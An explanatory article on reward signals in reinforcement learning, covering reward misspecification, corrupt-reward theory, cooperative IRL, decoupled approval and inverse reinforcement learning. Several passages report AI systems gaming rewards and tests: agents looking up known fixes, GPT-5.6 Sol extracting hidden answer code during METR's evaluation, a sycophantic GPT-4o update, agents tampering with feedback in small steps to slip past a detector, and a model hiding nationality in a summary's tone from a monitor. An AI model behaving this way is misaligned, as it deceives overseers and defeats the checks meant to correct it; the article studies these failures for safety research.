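# Obtaining reward signals from demonstrations, stories and sparse labels

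## What a reward signal is and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. A programmer may write a formula for it, a person may assign scores, or a second program may estimate the scores from data. The agent has no other information about what its designers want, so if the wrong behavior earns high rewards, training makes that behavior more likely.

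### Rewards, policies and returns

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

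Suppose a robot cleans a flat that consists of a kitchen and a hall. The state records which room the robot is in, which rooms are dirty and whether the robot's dustbin holds anything. The robot can vacuum, move to the other room or wait. The designer gives it 1 point for vacuuming a dirty room, which leaves the room clean, and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An example is "vacuum if the room is dirty, otherwise move". Running this policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions, such as "kitchen dirty, vacuum; kitchen clean, move; hall dirty, vacuum".

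The agent aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the trajectory above has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. If the robot walked past the kitchen dirt, cleaned the hall and then came back, the return would be 0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.729, or about 1.63. With γ = 1, both returns would be 2, and the robot would have no reason to prefer the shorter route.

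Suppose the robot can also tip its dustbin out onto the floor. It can then vacuum the kitchen, tip the dust out and repeat this for ever. The return is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, nearly three times what it gets for cleaning the flat and stopping. Every optimal policy under this reward function keeps making dirt, even though the designer wanted a clean flat.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward, the reward function that would express what the designers want, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward the agent optimises and the true reward. Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits this mismatch, earning a high observed reward but a low true reward.

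### Why hand-written rewards fail

The best-known real case is an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people understand the game as a race to the finish, but players score by hitting targets along the route. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It lost every race, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

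In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for progress towards a goal because it reaches the goal itself too rarely to learn from. These extra rewards can change which policy is best, unless the designer arranges them so that they add up to zero over any loop.

Rewarding only the final outcome does not remove the problem. In another of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A fuller rule would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the blue block. Conditions like these are easy to leave out because a person asked to stack two blocks would not need to be told them.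 Designers also rely on assumptions that never occur to them. In one simulation, a bug in the physics let a robot that was supposed to learn to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

OpenAI explains that it is often infeasible to specify exactly what one wants, so designers use proxies that are imperfect but easy to measure. These often work well enough, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that they may work less well as learning algorithms improve. A weak algorithm may never find the intricate solution that exploits a small error in the reward, so it does roughly what the designer meant. A stronger one finds that solution, so a reward function that was adequate for one agent can be useless for its successor.

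### Rewards for language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In pretraining, developors train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which yields a base model that can continue almost any passage. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they continue this training on a smaller set of example answers. At OpenAI, humans or existing models write these answers, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them with a mixture of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated kind of response more likely. Text generation fits the MDP: the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends it. Sun and van der Schaar point out that the reward function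 is missing, since a conversation, unlike a game, doesn't come with a score.

One way to fill the gap is a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, which most people find easier than writing a good answer themselves. To turn choices into numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b on prompt x is

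σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's output. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Developers adjust the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every answer's reward would fit the data just as well. The rewards can therefore rank answers but don't measure how good any answer is in absolute terms. The developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to score highly on it. They usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the learned reward is imperfect and hard optimisation can exploit its flaws.

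For some tasks, a program can check the answer. It compares the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small checks that the code gives the right output for a given input. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This avoids an annotator's lapses of taste and attention, but the reward can be wrong if the known solution or the tests are wrong. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a method for single-answer coding tasks in which models wrote candidate tests, and the tests on which independently generated solutions agreed most were kept. This method could keep a wrong test if most of the solutions shared the same mistake.

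A correct key is not enough either. The Qwen team also trained agents to repair faults in real software, where the true fix was already public, and some agents learned to look it up. The team had closed the obvious routes beforehand, but the agents found others as they grew more capable during training, until the team added a filter that blocked such requests. When the team read the transcripts by hand, it found the practice effectively gone. This is somewhat reassuring, but people reading transcripts mostly find the tricks they know to look for. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports the same tendency in the company's own agents, and further checking turned up many routes that the engineers had neither seen in training nor closed.

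Models also cheat when no training reward is at stake. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and used strategies that the tasks disallowed. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software, and the time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

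| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks also affect the rate. The model was gaming a test, not a training reward. METR's scores were not fed back into the model, and we cannot tell from them which rewards in OpenAI's training, if any, produced the habit. But in both this test and the boat race, the score stood in for something else, and the agent found a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

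Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results listed in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that studies disagree on whether they cheat more often.

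### The rule, the sensor and the person

Everitt and colleagues treat all errors in reward as one formal problem. To repair a reward signal, though, it helps to know where the error is, because errors in different places need different repairs.

The rule itself may be wrong, as with the boat and the Lego block. Learned rewards can have this fault as well as hand-written ones. OpenAI's models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, a habit that the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In an audit, the signal tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them in 76.2% of the datasets. The developers applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Later fine-tuning data also included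 model outputs that contained the words, which reinforced the habit. A more accurate sensor would not have helped, because the fault was in what the signal rewarded.

Even if the rule is right, the sensor or the channel that delivers the reward may be faulty. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. This could happen even if the robot had a good rule, such as "Keep the house clean". In their more extreme example, an intelligent agent takes control of the channel and gives itself reward. These are thought experiments, but Krakovna and colleagues observe that any reward function has a physical form, such as a file on a computer, and that an agent acting in the real world may be able to reach it.

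The error may also come from the person who supplies the evidence. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on human judgments to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that the evaluators thought it had succeeded. User feedback can also distort a reward signal without anyone being tricked. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. The new training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, so the ratings were probably not the only cause. Most of the pre-release tests looked good, including trials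 with users, who liked the model.

A related error occurs when the learner misreads a person who has done nothing wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that takes a supervisor's action in some state as a sign that the supervisor wants to stay there, and so concludes that the state is much better than it is.

### Demonstrations, stories and a few good labels

Each of the following sources replaces some of the designer's formula with evidence.

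A demonstration is a trajectory or written answer from someone who does the task as it should be done. It can convey goals that nobody knows how to write down, such as driving considerately.

Stories describe what people do, what happens as a result and often what others think of it. An agent could learn from stories which outcomes people value without experiencing the situations itself.

Sparse labels are a small number of careful reward judgments, made in cases where the designers can trust them. Semi-supervised reward learning uses these labels to infer rewards for a much larger amount of unlabeled experience.

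A learner can use demonstrations either to copy the behaviour or to infer the reward behind it. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Pretraining and SFT are both behaviour cloning in this sense. Behaviour cloning would probably have fixed the boat's behaviour, since nearly all human players try to finish the race. But a small mistake takes the learner into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy and makes further mistakes. If the learner errs with probability ε in familiar states, the upper bound that Sun and van der Schaar cite for the expected number of errors over T steps grows with T²ε. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that term is 10. If the learner can practise in the environment and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, the term drops to Tε, or 0.1.

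Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that the demonstrated behaviour would maximise, then trains an agent on that function instead of training it to copy the behaviour. For example, a robot that has only copied a route from the kitchen to the hall gets stuck when someone shuts the door, but if it has correctly inferred that the goal was a clean hall, it can look for another way there. If the inference is wrong, the agent pursues the wrong goal just as resourcefully.

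## Choosing where the evidence about reward comes from

Demonstrations, stories and labels can contain errors, just as a hand-written formula can, so a designer choosing between them needs to know which errors the agent could detect. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues compared four sources of evidence in one mathematical model: ordinary reinforcement learning, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (in which the agent watches a person act), learning values from stories, and semi-supervised reinforcement learning from sparse labels. They found stories and sparse labels the safest, mainly because these let an agent learn about a situation without being in it.

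### Corrupt reward MDPs

A corrupt reward MDP is an ordinary MDP with a corruption function added. This function takes the current state and its true reward, and returns the reward that the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

Here Ṙ(s) is the true reward of state s, R̂(s) is the observed reward, C_s is the corruption function in that state, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. A state is corrupt if C_s changes its reward. In the shower that short-circuits the robot's sensor, C_s turns every true reward into 1. In the boat race, C_s raises the reward on the lagoon loop.

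Corruption of this kind is harder to deal with than noise. A noisy sensor reads too high on some visits and too low on others, so the agent can average its readings, but the shower gives the same false reading of 1 every time, so averaging can't correct it. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) deals with a case in between. An adversary may replace rewards with any value, but only in a random portion of the samples, so the algorithm still gets some genuine readings from each state.

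Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is the true reward the best policy for the environment would collect minus the true reward the agent collects. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the environments the agent might be in.

If there is no limit on corruption, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst possible policy. This is the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards, and its proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. In the mirror image, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function compensates so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and any increase in its true reward in one is matched by an equal decrease in the other.

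Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in an environment would collect 90 points of true reward and the worst would collect 10. An agent that collects g points in this environment collects 100 − g in its mirror image, so the worst policy becomes the best and collects 90. The agent's regret is 90 − g in the original and g − 10 in the mirror image. These add up to 80 whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is 40 or more, which is half the worst policy's regret of 80.

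Suspicion alone therefore doesn't help the robot in the shower. The robot could avoid the shower because the high reward there might be false, and bake cakes instead. But the reward for baking cakes might equally be the false one.

### Treating the reward only as evidence

The designer therefore has to assume something about the corruption. The shower and lagoon examples rule out assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that the designers have made certain states safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the lab, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt.

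They also make the environment easy. The agent can reach every state and stay there indefinitely, and high rewards are common. For example, at least half the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Even so, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can fail badly, because it goes to the state with the highest observed reward.

A more careful agent would maximise its expected true reward and use the observed reward only as evidence about it. Yet its average regret per step can still reach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, this is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

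To see why, suppose that the careful agent has visited every state and settled in the one that looks best given its readings and prior beliefs. Another possible environment gives the same readings, but in it the chosen state is corrupt and its true reward is the lowest, 1/n. The state with the lowest reading is also corrupt, and its true reward is 1. Only two states are corrupt, so this environment satisfies the assumption with q = 2. The agent can't tell which of the two environments it is in, so in the second it stays in the worst state forever.

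This is a worst case, and a careful agent with sensible prior beliefs may often do better. But the agent can't get those beliefs from the readings, which contain no information about which readings are false. Quantilisation, choosing at random among options with high observed reward, reduces the damage if corrupt states are rare. The alternative is to give the agent better evidence.

### Decoupled feedback

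In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If the reward it observes there is too high, it never receives evidence that contradicts it. Decoupled feedback is evidence about a state's reward that the agent can receive while in a different state. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether it should stand in the shower.

In the formal model, an agent in state s sees a randomly chosen state s′ and a reading of the reward for s′, R̂_s(s′). The reading is blank if the agent can't observe s′ from s. Corruption now depends on the state the agent observes from. A corrupt state can give false readings about any state, while a state that isn't corrupt gives only true or blank readings.

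Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, it can observe both states' rewards from either state, and each time it observes 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. An ordinary agent observes only the reward of the state it is in, which is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt to explain these observations.

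| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states, ordinary feedback | Corrupt states, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | none | none |
| 0 and 0 | state 2 | both |
| 1 and 1 | state 1 | both |
| 1 and 0 | both | both |

Since the two states can't both be corrupt, the ordinary agent can rule out only the last row, which leaves three possible reward functions. The agent with decoupled feedback can rule out every row but the first.

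The same reasoning works with more states. An agent can learn the true reward function if it can observe each state either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. In the first case, it trusts the reading from the safe state. In the second, it takes a majority vote, which works because at most q of the readings are false, so more than q are true, and the true readings all agree. If q = 1, for instance, two readings could tie but three could not.

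The agent also needs time to collect the readings. Because it can get from any state to any other, even a random walk will reach every viewpoint and reveal every state visible from there in a finite expected time. Once the careful agent has this kind of evidence, its average regret falls towards zero.

A finite number of steps can still be very large. The proof's upper bound is 4D·A^(2D)·S³ steps, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and D is the expected travel time between the two states farthest apart. With 10 states, 4 actions and a travel time of 5 steps, the bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that explored sensibly would need far fewer, but the proof covers only random wandering.

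### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. Both players' actions affect what happens next. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the human act. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it.

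Ordinary IRL leaves out teaching because it assumes that the demonstrator acts as if the robot weren't there. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human makes two items of office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples, and on her own she would make two, worth 1.02. A robot that initially considered all values of θ equally likely would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that takes this as a hint that she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

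Safety researchers have disagreed about whether corrupt evidence could mislead an agent that infers a human's reward function from the human's behaviour. Some argued that it couldn't, because the agent uses what it sees only as evidence about the human's reward and gains nothing by falsifying it. Others thought the agent was as vulnerable as any other, because it observes only behaviour and never the reward function itself. Everitt and colleagues constructed an example in which the agent goes wrong.

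The example has two states, which could be a kitchen and a hall. The robot can move to either room at will, or it can wait and let the human's action influence which room comes next. In the hall, the robot always sees her choose the hall. There are two explanations that fit everything it observes:

- She prefers the kitchen, but the robot misreads her actions in the hall. She really chooses the kitchen each time, and this works half the time.
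- She prefers the hall, and the robot sees her correctly. She chooses to stay in the hall, but this works only half the time.

Either way, the robot sees her choose the hall and then ends up in the kitchen half the time. Waiting in the kitchen doesn't help, because her actions there don't affect what happens next and so reveal nothing about her preference. If the robot considers faulty perception less likely than sound perception, its best guess is that she prefers the hall. It goes there and stays, and if she prefers the kitchen, its regret is as high as possible. The robot fails because its only viewpoint is corrupt, not because it was trying to deceive itself. The example is more contrived than a shower that short-circuits a sensor, so cooperative IRL may still be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learning.

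Cooperative IRL also takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state (here θ) is hidden. This is much easier than solving a general game of hidden information, but still hard. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on cooperative IRL games, also known as assistance games, used small grids and about ten or fewer possible reward parameters. The paper's own Minecraft-like environment has about 10^400 possible reward parameters.

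Two papers from July 2026 show what remains difficult. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes full planning as still intractable while a robot is running, and gives exact solutions for problems in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game, whose long-run reward is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of policies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

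### How the four sources rank

Everitt and colleagues rank the sources by how easily each could meet the learnability condition.

Ordinary reinforcement learning comes last. The agent can observe a state's reward only while in that state, so the condition holds only if there is no corruption.

Cooperative IRL is a borderline case. If the human goes left when she could have gone right, the agent learns that left leads somewhere at least as good. But her choice is evidence only about states within a few steps of the current one, so for many states the agent will have too few sources of evidence for the reliable ones to outnumber q corrupt ones.

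Stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning are tied as the best sources of evidence about reward. A story can describe almost any state, and an agent can hear stories in many places, so getting more than 2q viewpoints is realistic. This is part of the appeal of systems such as Quixote, which derives rewards from stories. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a supervisor can evaluate any state while the agent is in the lab, where the designers have checked that its sensors work.

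Agents that learn from the higher-ranked sources are also harder to build. In 2017, the authors considered ordinary reinforcement learning agents the easiest, followed by cooperative IRL agents, with the other two hardest. Large language models have since made stories much easier for machines to process. The authors also recommend combining sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgments.

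Only the last place in this ranking follows strictly from the theorem. The others depend on estimates of how many viewpoints a typical agent would have. The paper makes these estimates informally for cooperative IRL, from a description of the problem, and lists a general method for making them as an open question. A household robot that watched people in every room might do better than estimated, and one that got all its stories through a single faulty microphone would do worse.

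### Errors that are the same everywhere

The bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers only corruption that depends on where the agent is when it observes. Suppose that in the two-state example the true rewards are 1 and 0, but the evaluator believes they are 0 and 1. She gives the same false answers in both states, so the agent becomes certain of a reward function that is exactly backwards. Asking from more states would not help, because she would repeat the same mistake there. In the model's terms, every state is corrupt, which breaks the assumption that at most q are.

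The same is true of a biased storyteller or a demonstrator with a bad habit. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational demonstrators and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. (Some IRL methods model systematic human error directly.) Their ranking is therefore a good guide to which sources can still work when a sensor is broken, but a designer cannot use it to determine whose stories or judgments are right.

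Decoupling could only partly solve even the boat race problem. In the model, the high score on the loop counts as corruption in those states. But if the boat could have queried the loop's reward from other states, and the designers had used the same scoring formula to answer, the loop would have scored just as highly. They would have needed an evaluator who judged by something other than the score, such as a person who wanted the boat to finish.

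The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, that the number of states is finite and that the corruption function never changes. An agent that can alter its own sources of evidence might break the last assumption. For example, an agent that learns from stories might find a place where it hears only stories that praise it.

### Decoupled approval

Later work has concentrated on reward tampering, in which agents interfere with their own feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and describes design principles that together remove the incentive for both. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also lists feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the users who train a learned reward.

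*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to actions. A supervisor scores how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences, so the agent can learn to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. The agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and trains only on that score.

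Suppose an agent can work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score comes back. If the agent always receives the score for the action it has just taken, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose it asks for the score of an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and it currently tampers half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the scores for both actions. The scores average 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so the agent learns to work.

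Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general if tampering adds the same amount to the score for every action. They then test it in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, and an agent can change the score by pushing the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
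| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Direct access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with direct access to the true reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate roughly indicates how often tampering happens by accident. Decoupled approval matched that rate, but most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from using approval at all, decoupled or not.

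The tampering detector shows the risk of relying on penalties. It detected tampering by a standard agent it had not encountered before, ending 98% of that agent's episodes. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

For most agents, these results are averages of only two training runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was far more accurate and plentiful than a person's would be. People might also find it harder to judge an action the agent did not take, because they never see its consequences. The proof also fails for an action that raises only its own score, for example if an agent talked its supervisor into liking that particular action.

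### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method from Google DeepMind called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent optimises only the reward for its current step and relies on an overseer's approval for foresight. That approval must depend on whether the step looks sensible to the overseer, not on how things turn out.

In one experiment, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not when trained with MONA. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch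 this use of tone.

The researchers then had a frozen model finish the task from each summary and used its result as the approval. Hidden messages about nationality came back. Farquhar and colleagues describe this variant as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The agent no longer benefited from coordinating with its own later decisions, but it could still influence the frozen model. Separating the evidence from the agent's own future is therefore not enough if the agent can still affect the outcome that supplies the evidence. MONA also doesn't address single-step errors, such as flattering a user, or remove the agent's incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval.

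A designer would usually have to learn the approval from data. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, ordinary reinforcement learning led to this trick in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. With the best learned approval, the trick never appeared, but the agent showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases. Heath points out that such a limited agent has little opportunity to cheat. Most results also came from single runs, and training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. These results therefore don't show that learned approval is safe.

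Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied the opposite extreme, in which a model grades its own work. They trained two small language models on three tasks. When the model's grade was also its reward, its grades for summaries exceeded their measured quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model graded itself but its reward came from an outside measure, the gap was about 0.55. Separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive to inflate it, but much of the overconfidence remained, so a designer who used those grades as evidence would still be relying on a biased evaluator. Larger models may behave differently.

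These experiments all concern approval and grades, so they provide evidence about the value of decoupling but don't directly compare demonstrations with stories or labels. To choose among those sources, it helps most to know which error is more likely. If the designers mainly distrust the agent's sensors, stories or evaluations from a safe place are the best options. If they mainly distrust the people supplying the evidence, they need people or sources unlikely to share the same mistake.

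| Source | What it needs | What it costs | Which fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | A signal that is right in every state the agent can reach | Little, as it is the easiest to build | The agent can't detect a false reward |
| Cooperative IRL | A person who knows the goal and acts where the agent can watch | Heavy computation and the person's time | Misread actions where there are few viewpoints; the person's bad habits |
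| Stories | Stories about the relevant situations, through channels that mostly work | Gathering and interpreting the stories | Biases that the storytellers share |
| Semi-supervised labels | A safe place for evaluation and a supervisor who can judge the cases | Expert time for each label | The supervisor's consistent mistakes; wrong guesses about unlabelled cases |
| Decoupled approval | A supervisor who can foresee the consequences of actions not taken | Frequent, demanding feedback | Actions that raise their own score; the supervisor's mistakes |

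## Inferring a reward function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses recordings of what someone did to estimate a reward function that explains their behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A hand-written reward could give the car a point for bringing its speed closer to that of the traffic, but the car must also keep a safe distance behind one vehicle without cutting in front of the next. A designer would have to add terms for these requirements and adjust their weights by trial and error. IRL instead estimates the weights from recordings of real merges.

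The work has four steps:

1. Decide what the reward can depend on. The designer usually lists features, which are numbers that describe a state or action, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, and the task is to find the weights. A neural network can take the place of the list.
2. Choose a model of how the demonstrator acts. The simplest is that they always take the best action.
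3. Fit the reward, by finding the weights under which this model best explains the recordings.
4. Train a policy on the learned reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The first two steps are assumptions, and the data can only partly correct them. If drivers slow down near schools and no feature marks a school, the algorithm will fit a reward that attributes the slowing to something else. Algorithms differ mostly in the second and third steps.

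### Making the demonstrated policy optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem and three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, and characterise all the reward functions under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal.

Suppose that the designer knows the demonstrator's whole policy π and how the environment responds to each action. Let R be the list of unknown rewards, one for each state. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrated policy, and P_a is the same table for someone who always takes action a. The value of a state is the return that the demonstrator collects from there on. The values satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better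 states on average. The condition, which Brown University (2024) presents in its lecture slides with the signs reversed, is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Everything here except R is a known number, so these are linear inequalities, and standard software can solve them.

Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move between a kitchen and a hall, and the demonstrator always goes to the hall and stays there. The inequalities then require only that the hall's reward be at least as high as the kitchen's. Rewards of 1 for the hall and 0 for the kitchen satisfy this, but so do rewards of 0 for both. In fact, zero reward everywhere satisfies the inequalities for any policy, because the left-hand side is then zero. All policies earn the same reward, so the demonstrator's is as good as any other.

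*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward isn't constant, because an indifferent agent might happen to behave just as one with real preferences would. More data of the same kind would not resolve this ambiguity. An algorithm therefore has to assume that the demonstrator cares about something, and it will be wrong about a demonstrator who doesn't.

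Ng and Russell make this assumption by adding an objective. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, they look for one that makes the demonstrated actions better than the alternatives by as much as possible, while limiting the size of each reward and penalizing large ones. If the limits are −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, the robot gets a reward of 1 in the hall and −1 in the kitchen. The order is right, but the limits determine the size of the gap, so a demonstrator who only slightly preferred the hall would have produced the same answer.

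Later versions modify the method but keep its linear inequalities. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) adds a small number of trajectories from a worse policy and picks the reward that separates them most from the expert's. The choice of reward then depends on examples of bad behaviour rather than an arbitrary preference for large gaps. The version in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows each inequality to be violated by some amount for a penalty, so a single odd action by the demonstrator doesn't rule out the true reward.

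### Matching the demonstrator's features

Designers rarely know a demonstrator's whole policy, and even when they do, many reward functions would explain it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that an agent can perform as well as the demonstrator without identifying the true reward.

They define the feature expectations of a policy as the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

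μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expected return is the same weighted sum of these totals, w·μ(π). Two drivers who spend the same amount of time in each lane and collide equally often therefore get the same return, whatever the weights are. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1 and the agent's totals are within ε of the expert's, their returns also differ by at most ε.

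The algorithm searches for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below ε.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

In each round, the algorithm searches for a reward on which the expert scores higher than all the agent's earlier policies, then trains a new policy to do well on that reward. When no such reward is left, at least one of the policies is nearly as good as the expert on the true reward. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or have the agent pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the expert's.

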